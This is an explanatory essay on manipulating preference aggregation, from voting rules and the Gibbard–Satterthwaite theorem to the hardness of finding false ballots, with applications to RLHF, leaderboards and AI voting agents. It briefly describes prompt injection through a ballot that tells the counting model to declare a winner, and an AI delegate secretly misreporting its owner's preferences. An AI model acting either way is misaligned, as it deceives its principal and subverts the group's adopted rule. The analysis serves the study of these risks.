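# How AI Systems That Aggregate Preferences Can Be Manipulated

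## How machines combine preferences, and what counts as manipulation

Social choice theory studies how a group can turn its members' differing preferences into one decision. It grew out of arguments about elections. In 1770 Jean-Charles de Borda proposed to the French Academy of Science that voters rank all the candidates and that each candidate earn points according to rank. When Condorcet and others objected that a voter could get a better result by ranking dishonestly, Borda replied, "My scheme is only intended for honest men" (quoted in Dowding and van Hees, 2006, *In Praise of Manipulation*).

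Machines now do a good deal of this combining. Developers train language models on many people's judgments of which answer is better, and websites rank the finished models by visitors' votes. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) argue that many machine-learning systems already carry out social choice, often without anyone having examined which rule they apply or why. These systems also face Borda's difficulty, because wherever a result depends on what people report, somebody may do better by reporting something else.

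### Four ways to count the same ballots

A voting rule takes everyone's reported preferences and returns one outcome. Each voter's report is a ballot, and the list of all ballots is the profile. A ballot is sincere if it states the voter's true preferences. The theory usually treats these as a ranking of the options from best to worst, which does not record how much better one option is than the next.

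A great deal hangs on the choice of rule, as Pacuit, in *Voting Methods*, shows with a profile of 21 voters and four candidates. Each row is one ranking, best candidate first:

| Number of voters | Their ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | A, B, C, D |
| 5 | A, C, B, D |
| 7 | B, D, C, A |
| 6 | C, B, D, A |

Under plurality, each voter names one option, and the option with the most votes wins. Here A wins with eight votes to B's seven and C's six, although 13 of the 21 voters rank A last.

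The Borda count uses the whole ballot. With four options, it gives three points for first place, two for second, one for third and none for last, and elects the option with the most points. B wins with 44, ahead of C with 38, A with 24 and D with 20.

Instant-runoff voting, which Pacuit calls the Hare rule, removes the option with the fewest first-place votes, moves each of its ballots to the next surviving option on that ballot, and repeats. It removes D first, then C. C's six ballots pass to B, which beats A by 13 to 8.

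The Schulze method compares options head to head, and an option that beats every other one wins outright, as C does by beating A 13 to 8, B 11 to 10 and D 14 to 7. But the results can also form a cycle, such as when X beats Y by seven votes, Y beats Z by five and Z beats X by three. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze, 2018) handles this by comparing chains of victories, where a chain's strength is the smallest margin in it. The chain from X through Y to Z has strength five and the link from Z back to X has strength three, so X finishes above Z. By the same comparison, X also finishes above Y. Schulze counts more than 200 organizations, with over four million members, that use the method as of October 2026.

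So the same sincere ballots elect A, B or C depending on the counting rule. Since there is no neutral "will of the group" to compare a result with, we can only identify manipulation by comparing the result with what the same rule would have produced from sincere ballots.

### A false ballot that pays

Five voters use the Borda count to choose among three options, giving 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and 0 to their third. They break ties alphabetically. Three voters rank the options a, b, c, and the other two rank them b, c, a. If everyone votes sincerely, b wins with 7 points, against 6 for a and 2 for c. If one of the first three voters reports a, c, b instead, b drops to 6 points and a wins the tie-break.

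| Ballots | a | b | c | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five sincere | 6 | 7 | 2 | b |
| One of the three reports a, c, b | 6 | 6 | 3 | a |

The voter cannot raise a's score, because this ballot already gives a the full two points. The false ballot moves one point from a's only serious rival to c, which is too far behind to win even with the extra point. This leaves a tied with its rival, and a wins the tie-break.

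Manipulation, in the strict sense, means casting a false ballot that brings the voter a result they truly prefer. A false ballot that changes nothing or backfires does not count. Conitzer and Walsh stress in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* that the word is a technical term, and that one may well doubt whether such a voter is manipulative in the everyday sense.

A rule is strategyproof if no voter can gain by casting a false ballot, whatever the others do. *Strategic Manipulation in Voting* (Endriss, 2024) defines this formally. Let F be the rule, R the profile of true preferences, and (R′ᵢ, R₋ᵢ) the profile in which voter i alone replaces the true ranking Rᵢ with a false one, R′ᵢ. Then F is strategyproof if there is no voter i, profile R and false ballot R′ᵢ for which Rᵢ ranks F(R′ᵢ, R₋ᵢ) above F(R). A single counterexample proves that a rule is not strategyproof, and the five-voter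 election is one for the Borda count.

A single ballot seldom decides a large election, so writers often extend the term "manipulation" to groups. Endriss gives a stylized version of Florida in 2000 in which Bush has 49% of first choices, Gore 40% and Nader 11%, and Nader's supporters all prefer Gore to Bush. Bush wins under plurality. If Nader's supporters all vote for Gore, Gore wins with 51%, though none of them could have changed the result alone. Instant-runoff voting would elect Gore without this coordination, but groups can manipulate it too. A research post by Nokia, the telecommunications company, describes 45 voters who rank A, B, C, 40 who rank B, C, A and 15 who rank C, A, B. C is eliminated, its ballots pass to A, and A wins. If the 40 voters who rank A last put C first, C wins with 55 votes, and they get their second choice instead of their last.

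A rule that fails the test may fail it only rarely. Nokia's simulations drew voters' preferences from Netflix users' film ratings. In them, some group could gain by voting strategically in fewer than 5% of elections under instant-runoff voting and in more than 80% under plurality. Tastes in films may not be distributed like opinions on policy, so the difference between the rules is more informative than either percentage.

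### From a person to a result

In a machine system, a preference starts with a person and may then pass through a delegate, an AI agent that forms opinions or casts ballots on the person's behalf. The person or delegate submits a report, and an aggregation rule combines it with everyone else's to produce a result. Nokia's post describes a hypothetical personal assistant that arranges a meeting by inferring which times would suit its owner from their working hours and commitments. It then votes on a time with the other participants' assistants, and the owner need never see a ballot.

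When an AI assistant votes as its owner's delegate, it can misstate the owner's preferences by mistake or on purpose, and only the second is manipulation. If the assistant wrongly guesses that its owner likes early mornings, the ballot is simply inaccurate. If it guesses correctly but reports a different ranking to secure a better time slot, it has manipulated the vote on its owner's behalf, possibly without the owner's knowledge.

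What counts as a report varies from system to system. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), labelers compare pairs of a model's outputs, and the developer trains the model to produce outputs of the kind they preferred. A model leaderboard ranks AI models by the votes of visitors who compare their answers. Agreement scoring promotes a contribution when people who usually disagree with each other both rate it well. A consensus statement is a text, often written by a language model, meant to express what a group can jointly accept. Participants' opinions feed the drafts, and their rankings can choose among them. Schulze lists one such system, Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, among the users of his method. Voting agents cast ballots on people's behalf.

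### Four kinds of interference

A false report by a legitimate voter is only one way to turn the five-voter election from b to a.

Another way to manipulate the result is to change the set of options. Suppose every ballot is honest, but someone adds a fourth option so similar to a that every voter ranks it directly below a. First place now earns three points. The totals become 11 for a, 9 for b, 6 for the new option and 4 for c, so a wins. Adding an option to change how the others rank is called strategic nomination. Such near-copies are called clones, and Schulze proves that his method is immune to them.

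An attacker can also change who votes, or how often. If one of a's three supporters votes twice, a and b tie on 8 points and a wins on the tie-break. If one of b's two supporters never receives a ballot, a wins by 6 to 5. *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* (Chavrimootoo, Clingerman and colleagues, 2026) treats tampering with the options and tampering with the electorate together, as electoral control. There are 44 standard types in the literature, which differ, among other things, in whether the attacker adds, deletes or partitions options or voters, and in whether the aim is to make an option win or to stop it from winning. The attacker in this theory is a chair who oversees the election. Online, the same power can be much easier to get, since anyone who can open a second account can add a voter, and anyone who can submit a draft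 can add an option.

The last kind is an attack on the software that reads the reports. Suppose a language model reads the five ballots, and one voter adds a sentence beneath a sincere ranking telling the model to record option a as the winner. If the model does so, this is prompt injection, which is text written so that a language model treats it as an instruction rather than as material to process. All the voters are entitled to vote and their rankings are true, but the model no longer applies the rule that the group adopted.

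The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem states that every rule for choosing among three or more options is manipulable unless it is dictatorial (always following the same voter's first choice) or prevents some option from ever winning. The theorem covers only false reports by legitimate voters. It assumes that the options and the electorate are fixed and that votes are counted correctly, so a rule can be strategyproof and still be easy to rig. For example, majority voting between two options is strategyproof, but a person with enough spare accounts can decide every such vote. Identity checks would stop that person, but they wouldn't prevent false reports like that of the voter who reported a, c, b.

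### Who loses, and who thinks it acceptable

When that voter succeeds, three people get their first choice instead of their second, and two get their last choice instead of their first. If Borda points are treated as units of benefit, social welfare (the average benefit to everyone concerned, by their true preferences) falls from 1.4 to 1.2. Treating them this way is a strong assumption, because rankings do not record how strongly people prefer one option to another.

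The outcome gets worse if every voter misreports. Suppose a's three supporters all report a, c, b. The other two voters see that a is about to win and prefer c to a, so they report c, b, a. The totals are now 7 for c, 6 for a and 2 for b, so c wins even though all five voters prefer b to c.

Conitzer and Walsh add harms that no single vote count would reveal. A popular option can lose because voters expect it to lose, and since few then vote for it, nobody finds out how popular it was. Well-informed voters cast more effective ballots than others. Voters also spend effort working out how to vote, which they could have put to better use. In its post, Nokia expects the problem to be more acute among software agents, because they may have the computing capacity to find complex strategies that people would miss.

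Some theorists are less troubled by manipulation. Macmillan's *The Manipulability of Voting Systems*, a textbook chapter, argues that misstating one's preferences on a ballot is typically no more wrong than bidding well below what a lamp is worth in a sealed-bid auction. Dowding and van Hees go further and argue that supporters of democracy should not worry about manipulation at all.

Dowding and van Hees first respond to the charge that manipulation is dishonest. A Nader supporter who votes for Gore does want Gore to win, given that Nader cannot, just as someone who buys beer because champagne is too expensive has not lied about their tastes. They call this sincere manipulation and prove that under plurality, any group that can manipulate at all can do so in this way. The defense is a good one for plurality, but it does not cover the five-voter election, where the voter gained by promoting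 c, the option they liked least. Merely moving a favored option to the top would not have helped, because a was already at the top. This matters for machine systems because, according to An and Du, the objectives developers use to train models on preferences often amount to the Borda count.

The remaining objections come from Mark Satterthwaite, one of the two people the theorem is named after. In his doctoral thesis he complained that strategic voting rewards skill, wastes effort, hides what voters and their representatives want, and makes results hard to predict. Dowding and van Hees reply that the real problem is unequal information. They argue that voters who need to know what others want will find out, and will learn to compromise and build coalitions along the way, which is much of democratic politics. A strategyproof rule would not end deceit either. In a two-candidate race, no voter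 gains by casting a false ballot, but one candidate's supporters can still pose as the other's, so that the other's real supporters think the race is won and stay home. Dowding and van Hees also point to simulations by Aki Lehtinen in which strategic voting under some well-known rules produced higher average utility than sincere voting.

The five-voter election gives them some support too. Three of the five voters rank candidate a first, and plurality, instant-runoff voting and the Schulze method would all have elected it on sincere ballots, so the manipulator only got the result that most other rules would have produced anyway. The argument from civic education is harder to apply to machines, because it depends on voters finding out for themselves what other people want. When a software delegate works out the best ballot, it gathers that information, and its owner may learn none of it.

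## The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem and the ways around it

Under the Borda count, plurality and instant-runoff voting, a voter can sometimes get a better result by casting a false ballot. In 1961 Michael Dummett and Robin Farquharson wrote that it "seems unlikely" that any voting procedure could make strategic voting pointless, but they proved a result of this kind only for what they called majority games (Vlek 2009, *Allan Gibbard*). The philosopher Allan Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved the conjecture for every significant voting system that doesn't involve chance. The economist Mark Satterthwaite proved it independently and published his proof in 1975.

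The theorem applies to any rule that accepts every possible profile of rankings and returns exactly one option without using chance. If such a rule is strategyproof and at least three options can win, then it is dictatorial, meaning that one particular voter always gets their favorite among the options that can win.

An option "can win" if at least one profile elects it. Barring options from ever winning therefore avoids the theorem only if one or two possible winners remain. Strategyproofness is also a very demanding standard, because a rule fails it if even one profile lets a voter gain by misreporting their ranking. Just five voters ranking three options can produce 7,776 profiles.

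### Why a strategyproof rule needs a dictator

Gibbard's proof relied on Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem about combining individual rankings into a group ranking. Later authors found direct proofs, and Reny (2001) calls those by Barberà, Benoît and Sen especially simple. Demuynck's lecture notes, *Gibbard Satterthwaite theorem* (2026), follow Sen's proof. The main tools in these notes are enough for a short proof with two voters.

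Suppose a strategyproof rule elects option a, and one voter then changes their ballot so that everything they ranked below a stays below a. Option a must still win. If the change made b win instead, there would be two possibilities:

- The old ballot ranked b above a. A voter who sincerely held the old ranking would then gain by casting the new ballot.
- The old ballot ranked b below a, and so the new one does too. A voter who sincerely held the new ranking would then gain by casting the old ballot.

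If a strategyproof rule picks a, it must still pick a after a voter changes their ballot without moving any alternative from below a to above it. This property is called monotonicity, and the Borda count lacks it. In the five-voter election of the previous section, a won when one voter reported a, c, b. If that voter reports a, b, c instead, b wins, although only b and c have traded places, both below a.

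Monotonicity implies that an option at the top of every ballot must win. The option wins in some profile, and raising it to the top of every ballot in that profile cannot make it lose. Monotonicity also implies that b cannot win if every voter ranks a above it. If b did win, we could move a to the top of every ballot without lifting anything new above b, so b would still win. That contradicts the first result, because a would then be at the top of every ballot.

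Now take two voters, Ann and Ben. Ann ranks a first and b second, Ben ranks b first and a second, and both rank every other option lower. The winner must be a or b. Suppose it is a, and let Ben move a to the bottom of his ballot. Option b cannot win now, because then Ben could have gained by burying a. No third option can win either, because both voters rank b above it. So a still wins. Ben cannot rank a any lower, so by monotonicity a wins whenever Ann ranks it first.

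If b had won at the start, the same argument would show that Ben can force b. So for any two options x and y, either Ann can force x or Ben can force y.

Suppose Ann can force a. Then Ben cannot force any other option, because if he could, the rule would have to elect two winners when Ann put a first and Ben put that option first. By the either-or, Ann can force c or Ben can force b. Ben cannot force b, so Ann can force c. Swapping b and c shows that she can force b as well. The same reasoning covers any further options, so Ann can force every option and is therefore a dictator.

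The argument fails with two options because it needs a third to pair with. For example, under the rule "a passes if anyone wants it", Ann and Ben can each force a, but neither can force b. This rule is strategyproof and has no dictator.

Demuynck extends the result to more voters by induction. He turns a rule for three voters into a rule for two by having the first two cast identical ballots. The new rule is also strategyproof, so it has a dictator. If the dictator is the third voter, that voter also dictates under the original rule. If it is the pair, then for each ballot the third voter might cast, one member of the pair dictates. It must be the same member every time, because otherwise the third voter could sometimes gain by casting a false ballot to change the dictator.

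### Scores, comparisons and written text

Replacing rankings with a richer kind of ballot would not solve the problem. Gibbard proved a more general theorem about what he called game forms. A game form is any scheme that makes an outcome depend on what individuals do. Formally, each of n players chooses a strategy from a set Sᵢ, and a function g turns the list of strategies (s₁, …, sₙ) into one outcome. A strategy is dominant for a player if, whatever the others do, no other strategy would give that player a better outcome. Gibbard proved that if a game form has at least three possible outcomes and every player has a dominant strategy whatever their preferences are, then one player can force any of those outcomes.

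If every player in a game form always has a dominant strategy, a helper program can turn the game form into a voting rule based on rankings. The program takes each player's ranking and plays the dominant strategy for that ranking on the player's behalf. No player has a reason to submit a false ranking, so the program and the game form together make up a strategyproof voting rule, which must have a dictator.

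To illustrate the problem, suppose voters score each option from 0 to 10, the highest total wins, and ties are broken alphabetically. One voter's honest scores are 10 for a, 6 for b and 0 for c. The table shows how the result depends on the score this voter gives b.

| Other voters' totals | b gets 0 | b gets 6 | b gets 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a 12, b 20, c 5 | a wins | b wins | b wins |
| a 2, b 12, c 20 | c wins | c wins | b wins |

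The voter needs to score b at 2 or less to get their favorite in the first case, and at 8 or more to keep out their least favorite in the second. No single ballot is best in both cases, and the honest score of 6 fails in both, so to vote well the voter has to guess what the others will do.

A strategy in a game form can be anything, such as a choice between two answers from a chatbot, a star rating or a page of prose. Suppose a language model reads everyone's opinions and returns a joint statement. If its weights and instructions are fixed and it uses no randomness, this is a game form in which the strategies are texts. If the model can return at least three different statements and no participant can force every one of them, then at least one participant could have preferences for which no text is best regardless of what the others write.

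With free text, it may be unclear what counts as a false ballot. A game form does not specify which strategy is honest, so, as Vlek explains, we can speak of manipulation only after we say which action honestly expresses each possible preference. But participants face a difficulty under any definition of honesty, because what they should write still depends on what others write.

### What the theorem leaves open

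The theorem guarantees that in some situation a voter can gain by casting a false ballot, but it does not establish how often such situations arise, how hard the false ballot is to find, or how much harm it does. Lederer (2024), in *Strategic Manipulation in Social Choice Theory*, cites work from the late 1970s showing that under several rules a single voter in a large electorate is unlikely to be able to change the result to their advantage.

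The theorem also does not predict whether people will try to manipulate a vote. Vlek lists ignorance, integrity and stupidity as reasons they might not, and quotes another writer's remark that the ignorance and stupidity in question are "just the ordinary conditions of human existence". But Lederer cites an estimate that at least 10% of voters in the 2019 British general election backed a party that was not their favorite because they thought it had a better chance of winning.

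A strategic vote can misfire if too many like-minded voters do the same and together overshoot the result they wanted, but this risk does not always protect a rule from manipulation. Slinko and White (2008), in *Is It Ever Safe to Vote Strategically?*, proved that under any non-dictatorial rule that can elect any of three or more options, a voter sometimes has a reason to vote strategically and knows that they will not end up worse off, however many voters with similar preferences do the same.

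To get around the theorem itself, a designer has to give up one of its assumptions.

### Allowing only two options

With two options, majority voting is strategyproof, because a false ballot can only help the option the voter likes less. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, for an odd number of voters, majority voting is also the only rule that always names a single winner, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and never makes an option lose because a voter moved it up (Grossi, 2021, *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*).

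But most decisions start with more than two options, and somebody has to narrow them down. A series of two-way votes does not solve this. In Nokia's example, 45 of the 100 voters rank A, B, C, 40 rank B, C, A and 15 rank C, A, B. If they all vote sincerely, first between two of the options and then between the winner and the third, the order of the votes decides the result.

| First vote | Second vote | Final winner |
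|---|---|---|
| A beats B, 60–40 | C beats A, 55–45 | C |
| B beats C, 85–15 | A beats B, 60–40 | A |
| C beats A, 55–45 | B beats C, 85–15 | B |

Whoever sets the order can therefore choose the winner. Voters also have a reason to vote strategically. If A faces B first, the 45 voters who rank C last can see that C will win. If they vote for B in the first round, B goes through and beats C, and they get their second choice instead of their last. Gibbard's theorem applies because the procedure as a whole has three possible outcomes, even though each round offers only two options.

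### Leaving part of the decision to chance

Suppose everyone puts a ballot in a hat, someone draws one at random, and its first choice wins. Nobody has a reason to lie, because a ballot decides the result if it is drawn and has no effect otherwise. Another method is to collect everyone's rankings, draw two options at random, and pick the one that a majority ranks higher. A false ranking can change that result only by electing whichever of the two the voter likes less.

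Both methods come from Gibbard's *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (1977), where he offers them as unattractive examples. The table shows their flaws by giving each option's chance of winning under them in the previous section's 21-voter election.

| Option | Random ballot | Random pair |
|---|---|---|
| A | 38% | 0% |
| B | 33% | 33% |
| C | 29% | 50% |
| D | 0% | 17% |

Drawing a ballot at random gives the best chance to A, which most voters rank last. Drawing a pair at random avoids this, but D wins one time in six even though every voter prefers B to D.

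Gibbard proved that we cannot do much better. He called a rule that uses chance strategyproof if no voter can ever raise their expected utility by submitting a false ranking, whatever utilities lie behind their true one. Every strategyproof rule based on rankings amounts to a lottery over simpler rules, each of which either depends on only one voter's ballot or restricts the result to a fixed pair of options. If there are at least three options and we also require that an option never wins when everyone prefers some other option to it, the only rules left are random dictatorships, which draw one voter with fixed probabilities and elect that voter's first choice. Lederer reports that relaxing this requirement slightly does not help much, because strategyproof rules that come close to meeting it are close to random dictatorships.

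A random dictatorship can at least be fair, since every voter can have the same chance of being drawn. Its great weakness, as Lederer points out, is that it leaves no room for compromise. Suppose three voters have three different favorites but all rank a fourth option second. Each values their favorite at 1, the fourth option at 0.9 and everything else at 0. A random dictatorship gives each voter an expected value of one third. The fourth option would give each voter 0.9, but it can never win. Gibbard showed that if we also require that no other lottery be better for everyone, even random dictatorship is ruled out and only an ordinary dictatorship remains.

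Gibbard (1978), in *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes*, extended the result from rankings to any scheme with finitely many players, strategies and options. So choosing words partly at random does not by itself protect a language model from manipulation.

### Electing several winners

The demand for exactly one winner is open to criticism. Endriss notes that if one voter wants x and another wants y, no rule can name a single winner without using chance and still treat both voters and both options alike. Declaring a tie seems more reasonable.

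Once a rule can return several winners, though, we need to know how voters compare sets of options. Endriss describes two simple types of voter. Optimists judge a set by their favorite option in it, and pessimists judge it by their least favorite. Duggan and Schwartz proved in 2000 that allowing ties does not help much if a rule must ensure that neither type can ever gain by a false ballot. If there are at least three options and each is the sole winner at some profile, then under any such rule there is a voter whose favorite is always among the winners.

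Such a voter has less power than a dictator, because other options may win as well. Every voter can have this privilege at once, under a rule that elects every option somebody ranks first. But in the 21-voter election that rule returns A, B and C, and the group still has to choose among them. Gibbard had argued that it makes no sense to ask whether a rule with ties is manipulable without considering how the ties will be broken. If the group breaks them by lot, for example, it has adopted a rule that uses chance, and his 1977 result applies.

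Some good rules pass a milder test, in which a false ballot counts as a gain only if the new set of winners is better on a fairly uncontroversial comparison. One that Lederer discusses, the top cycle, elects every option that can be linked to each of the others by a chain of head-to-head results in which each option beats or ties the next. In the 21-voter election the top cycle is C alone, but in the 100-voter example it contains all three options. Lederer's results suggest that, in general, a rule cannot be strategyproof if it names a single winner too often.

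Some groups want to elect several winners, such as the members of a committee. Lederer and his co-authors studied elections in which voters approve of parties and a rule divides a fixed number of seats among the parties. They proved that no such rule can treat all voters alike, be strategyproof, and guarantee proportional representation.

### Options on a line

The most useful way around the theorem is to drop the assumption that voters could rank the options in any order. Sometimes the options lie on a line, as budgets and age limits do. Preferences are single-peaked if each voter has one ideal point and likes options less the further they are from it on either side.

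Suppose five people are choosing a number between 0 and 1, and their ideal points are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. If the group takes the mean of their reports, honest reports give 0.4, but the last voter, who wants 0.6, can move the result to 0.48 by reporting 1.0. If the group takes the median, which is the middle report, the result is 0.4 whether the last voter reports 0.6 or 1.0.

| Last voter's report | Mean | Median |
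|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (honest) | 0.40 | 0.4 |
| 1.0 | 0.48 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.3 |

The same reasoning works for any odd number of voters. If your ideal point is above the median, reporting a higher point doesn't change the result. You can move the median only by reporting a point below it, which moves the result away from you. The same is true in reverse for voters below the median, and the median voter already gets their ideal point.

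Under the mean, the other four voters would change their reports too. Suppose the voters at 0.5 and 0.6 both report 1, and the other three report 0. The mean is 0.40 again, and nobody can improve their own result by changing their report. But the reports now contain little information about what anyone wants.

The median achieves this because it does not depend on how far away the other reports are. If the last voter's ideal point really were 1.0, the result would still be 0.4. The rule cannot give weight to sincere extremes without also giving weight to pretended ones. A designer can still shift the result by adding fixed reports to the pool. In this example, two extra reports of 0.3 lower the median from 0.4 to 0.3. This gives voters no new reason to lie, because honesty was already the best policy whatever the other reports were. Hervé Moulin characterized all strategyproof rules for single-peaked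 preferences in 1980.

All of this depends on what voters want, which a designer cannot dictate. Suppose the number is the budget for a bridge, and the last voter wants 0.6, enough to pay for the whole bridge. They would rather save the money than spend 0.4 on half a bridge, so they prefer 0.3 to 0.4. By reporting 0.1, they can lower the median from 0.4 to 0.3. This false report benefits them because their preferences are not single-peaked.

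When there are several numbers to choose, taking the median of each separately works if a voter's preference for one does not depend on the others. It can fail if, for instance, a voter wants to pay for library staff only if the building also gets enough money.

### Making people pay for their influence

A group can also use payments to give people an incentive to report their preferences honestly. In the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, everyone reports how much each option is worth to them, and the option with the highest total wins. Each person then pays an amount equal to the loss their participation causes the others. Here is an example with three people, whose values are in some unit of money.

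| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Cara | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 12 | 11 | 9 |

Option a wins. Without Ann, c would have won and been worth 9 to Ben and Cara together. They get only 2 from a, so Ann pays the difference of 7. Without Cara, b would have won and been worth 11 to Ann and Ben, who get 10 from a, so Cara pays 1. Ben pays nothing, because a would have won without him.

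Ben would rather have b, which is worth 5 to him. But to make b win, he would have to exaggerate and then pay 6, the difference between the 12 that Ann and Cara get from a and the 6 they get from b. He would end up worse off by 1.

To see why this works in general, write vᵢ(x) for the value of option x to person i. If x wins, person i pays the highest total the others could have had without them, minus the total the others get from x. So their net benefit is

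vᵢ(x) + (the others' total for x) − (the highest total the others could have had).

Person i's report cannot change the last term. The first two terms add up to the true value of x to person i plus the value the others reported for x. The mechanism picks the option with the highest reported total, so if person i reports honestly, it picks the option that is best for person i.

This gets around the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem because an outcome now includes what each person pays, and we can assume everyone prefers to pay less. Holmstrom (1979) notes that the method requires preferences to be additively separable and linear in money, meaning that an option's value to a person does not depend on how much money they have, and each unit of money always matters equally to them. Even when this holds, a person with little money may care a great deal about an option and still be unwilling to pay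 much for it. Holmstrom also proved that, over a broad range of possible preferences, only schemes with payments of this general kind make honesty a dominant strategy and always select the option with the highest total value.

Another weakness is that people can gain by lying together, even though each person acting alone does best by being honest. Suppose Ben and Cara both report that c is worth 20 to them. Option c now wins with a total of 40. It would also have won without either one of them, so neither pays anything. Ben gains 3 instead of nothing, and Cara gains 6 instead of the 1 she previously had left after her payment. Ann, whose favorite would have won on honest reports, gets nothing. One person who controlled both Ben's and Cara's accounts could do the same without anyone else's cooperation, so this weakness matters for systems anyone can join.

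## How hard it is to find a profitable false ballot, and what AI changes

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that profitable false ballots exist under almost any voting rule, but a voter still has to find one. In the late 1980s, a few researchers began looking for rules under which the search would take so long that voters might as well vote honestly.

### Hiding the false ballot behind a hard problem

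Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proposed this defense in 1989. *Manipulation Can Be Hard in Tractable Voting Systems Even for Constant-Sized Coalitions* (Menton and Singh, 2018) surveys the work that grew out of it. A manipulator has to work out whether, given everyone else's ballots, there is a ballot that would make a particular option win. A voter who can do this quickly can repeat it for each option they prefer to the current winner.

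Bartholdi and his co-authors wanted rules that make this problem NP-hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a "yes" is quick to verify given a solution, even if the solution is slow to find. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. A method is fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe there isn't one.

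A voting rule should make profitable false ballots hard to find without making the winner hard to compute, and some attractive rules fail this test. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proved that working out who won is NP-hard under any rule that meets three reasonable requirements: it must elect any option that beats all the others head to head, treat all options alike, and, whenever two groups of voters would separately reach the same ranking, give that ranking for the two groups combined.

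They did find one rule, second-order Copeland, that is easy to count but NP-hard to manipulate. It counts head-to-head victories and breaks ties by the strength of the defeated options. In 1991 Bartholdi and Orlin showed the same for the single transferable vote, which is essentially instant-runoff voting when there is one winner.

Their proof starts from a puzzle already known to be NP-hard. Given a set of items and a list of triples of those items, you must choose triples that together contain every item exactly once. Bartholdi and Orlin turn any such puzzle into an election with one ballot left to cast. The manipulator's favorite, c, has one more first-place vote than its main rival, w. But most other voters rank w above c, so c can win only if w is eliminated before any ballots transfer to it.

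Each item in the puzzle corresponds to an option whose supporters rank w next. Unless that option first gains two extra votes, it will drop out too early and its ballots will go to w. For each triple, the manipulator's ballot decides which of two weak options drops out first. One choice gives two votes to each of the three options in that triple, which is enough to keep them in. The other gives two votes to a further option, which needs enough of these votes to survive, and this limits how many triples the manipulator can use. A winning ballot therefore exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a fast way to find winning ballots would also solve the puzzle quickly.

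### Why hardness protects so few elections

NP-hardness is a claim about the worst case as the number of options grows. If P ≠ NP, as is widely believed, no fast method works for every election, but one could still work for nearly all the elections people hold. The proof turns even a small puzzle, with nine items and ten triples, into an election with 62 options and 5,907 voters. That case is still easy to solve for somebody who sees the puzzle behind it, because there are only 120 ways to choose three triples out of ten.

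When there are few options, a manipulator who knows the other ballots can simply work out the result for every ballot they could cast, then cast the one whose result they like best.

| Options | Possible rankings |
|---|---|
| 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 120 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 |
| 20 | about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ |

An ordinary computer can get through the ten-option case. Twenty options would defeat this method, but under some rules there is a shortcut.

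Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick found the shortcut themselves, a greedy algorithm that puts the option the manipulator wants to elect at the top of the ballot. It then fills each lower place with an option that can go there without overtaking the top one in the overall count. Under the Borda count, this means ranking the rivals from weakest to strongest.

Suppose seven people have voted on four options, and their ballots give b 12 points, c 11, a 10 and d 9. The eighth voter prefers a, then b, c and d. Ties go to the alphabetically first option.

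| Eighth ballot | a | b | c | d | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d (sincere) | 13 | 14 | 12 | 9 | b |
| a, d, c, b (weakest rival first) | 13 | 12 | 12 | 11 | a |

If this kind of ballot fails, no other ballot can succeed. If a winning ballot gave a strong rival more points than a weak one, the voter could swap the two. The strong rival would then have fewer points, and the weak one would have no more than the strong one had before the swap, so a would still win. The voter therefore needs to try only one ballot for each option they would like to elect. With ten options, that is at most nine ballots instead of 3,628,800.

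Two voters manipulating a Borda election together face a harder problem, because they have to divide the points between two ballots so that no rival gets too many in total. In 2011 two research teams proved this version NP-hard. But Menton and Singh describe a fast algorithm that finds a winning set of false ballots using at most one more manipulator than the minimum needed. A group that cannot solve the hard problem can therefore often succeed by recruiting one more member.

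### How often a random lie succeeds

Researchers have also studied whether a manipulator could guess a profitable false ballot instead of using an algorithm to find one. They assumed that every voter's ranking is random, with all rankings equally likely, and asked how often somebody could gain by casting a false ballot and how often a random false ballot would succeed.

*A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality* (Mossel and Rácz, 2011) completed a series of results on how often a voter can gain from a false ballot. For three options, Friedgut, Kalai, Keller and Nisan had shown that some voter can gain in at least a constant times ε⁶/n of profiles, where n is the number of voters and ε is the share of profiles whose result we would have to change to make the rule strategyproof. Their result had no bearing on how hard it is to find such a ballot, since a voter with three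 options has only six rankings to try.

Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel then covered four or more options, for rules that treat all options alike. They also showed that randomly shuffling four neighboring options on one voter's ballot, a very crude lie, works often enough to matter. Mossel and Rácz removed the condition that the rule treat all options alike, which many automated systems violate. One example they give is a search engine that combines other engines' results and, in child-safe mode, never puts an adult page first.

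Their theorem covers any number of options k from three upwards. If k is at least four, the chance that a random shuffle of this kind on a randomly chosen voter's ballot pays off is at least

ε¹⁵ / (10⁴¹ n⁶⁸ k¹⁶⁷).

The formula contains only fixed powers of n and k. If a random lie works with probability p, finding one that works takes about 1/p attempts on average. In complexity theory, a number of attempts that grows like a fixed power of the problem's size counts as manageable, however large the power. So a rule's profitable lies cannot nearly all be computationally hard to find, at least when voters' rankings are random.

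In practice, though, this guarantee is extremely weak. With 21 voters and four options, the corresponding lower bound on the share of manipulable profiles is less than one in 10²²⁷, even when ε is 1, its highest possible value. The original theorem already guarantees a much larger share, at least one of the roughly 10²⁹ possible profiles. Mossel and Rácz point out that they did not try to make the numbers tight. They also assume that every ranking is equally likely, which is unrealistic because people's preferences tend to cluster. Their theorem weakens the case for relying on NP-hardness, but it doesn't show that manipulation is common in any real electorate.

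### Manipulating with only a poll to go on

The greedy algorithm and the exhaustive search both assume that the manipulator knows how everyone else will vote. In the eight-voter election, the false ballot a, d, c, b worked because the seven other ballots gave d only 9 points. Suppose the voter knows only that b will win if they vote sincerely. The other seven ballots could then add up in either of these ways, among others:

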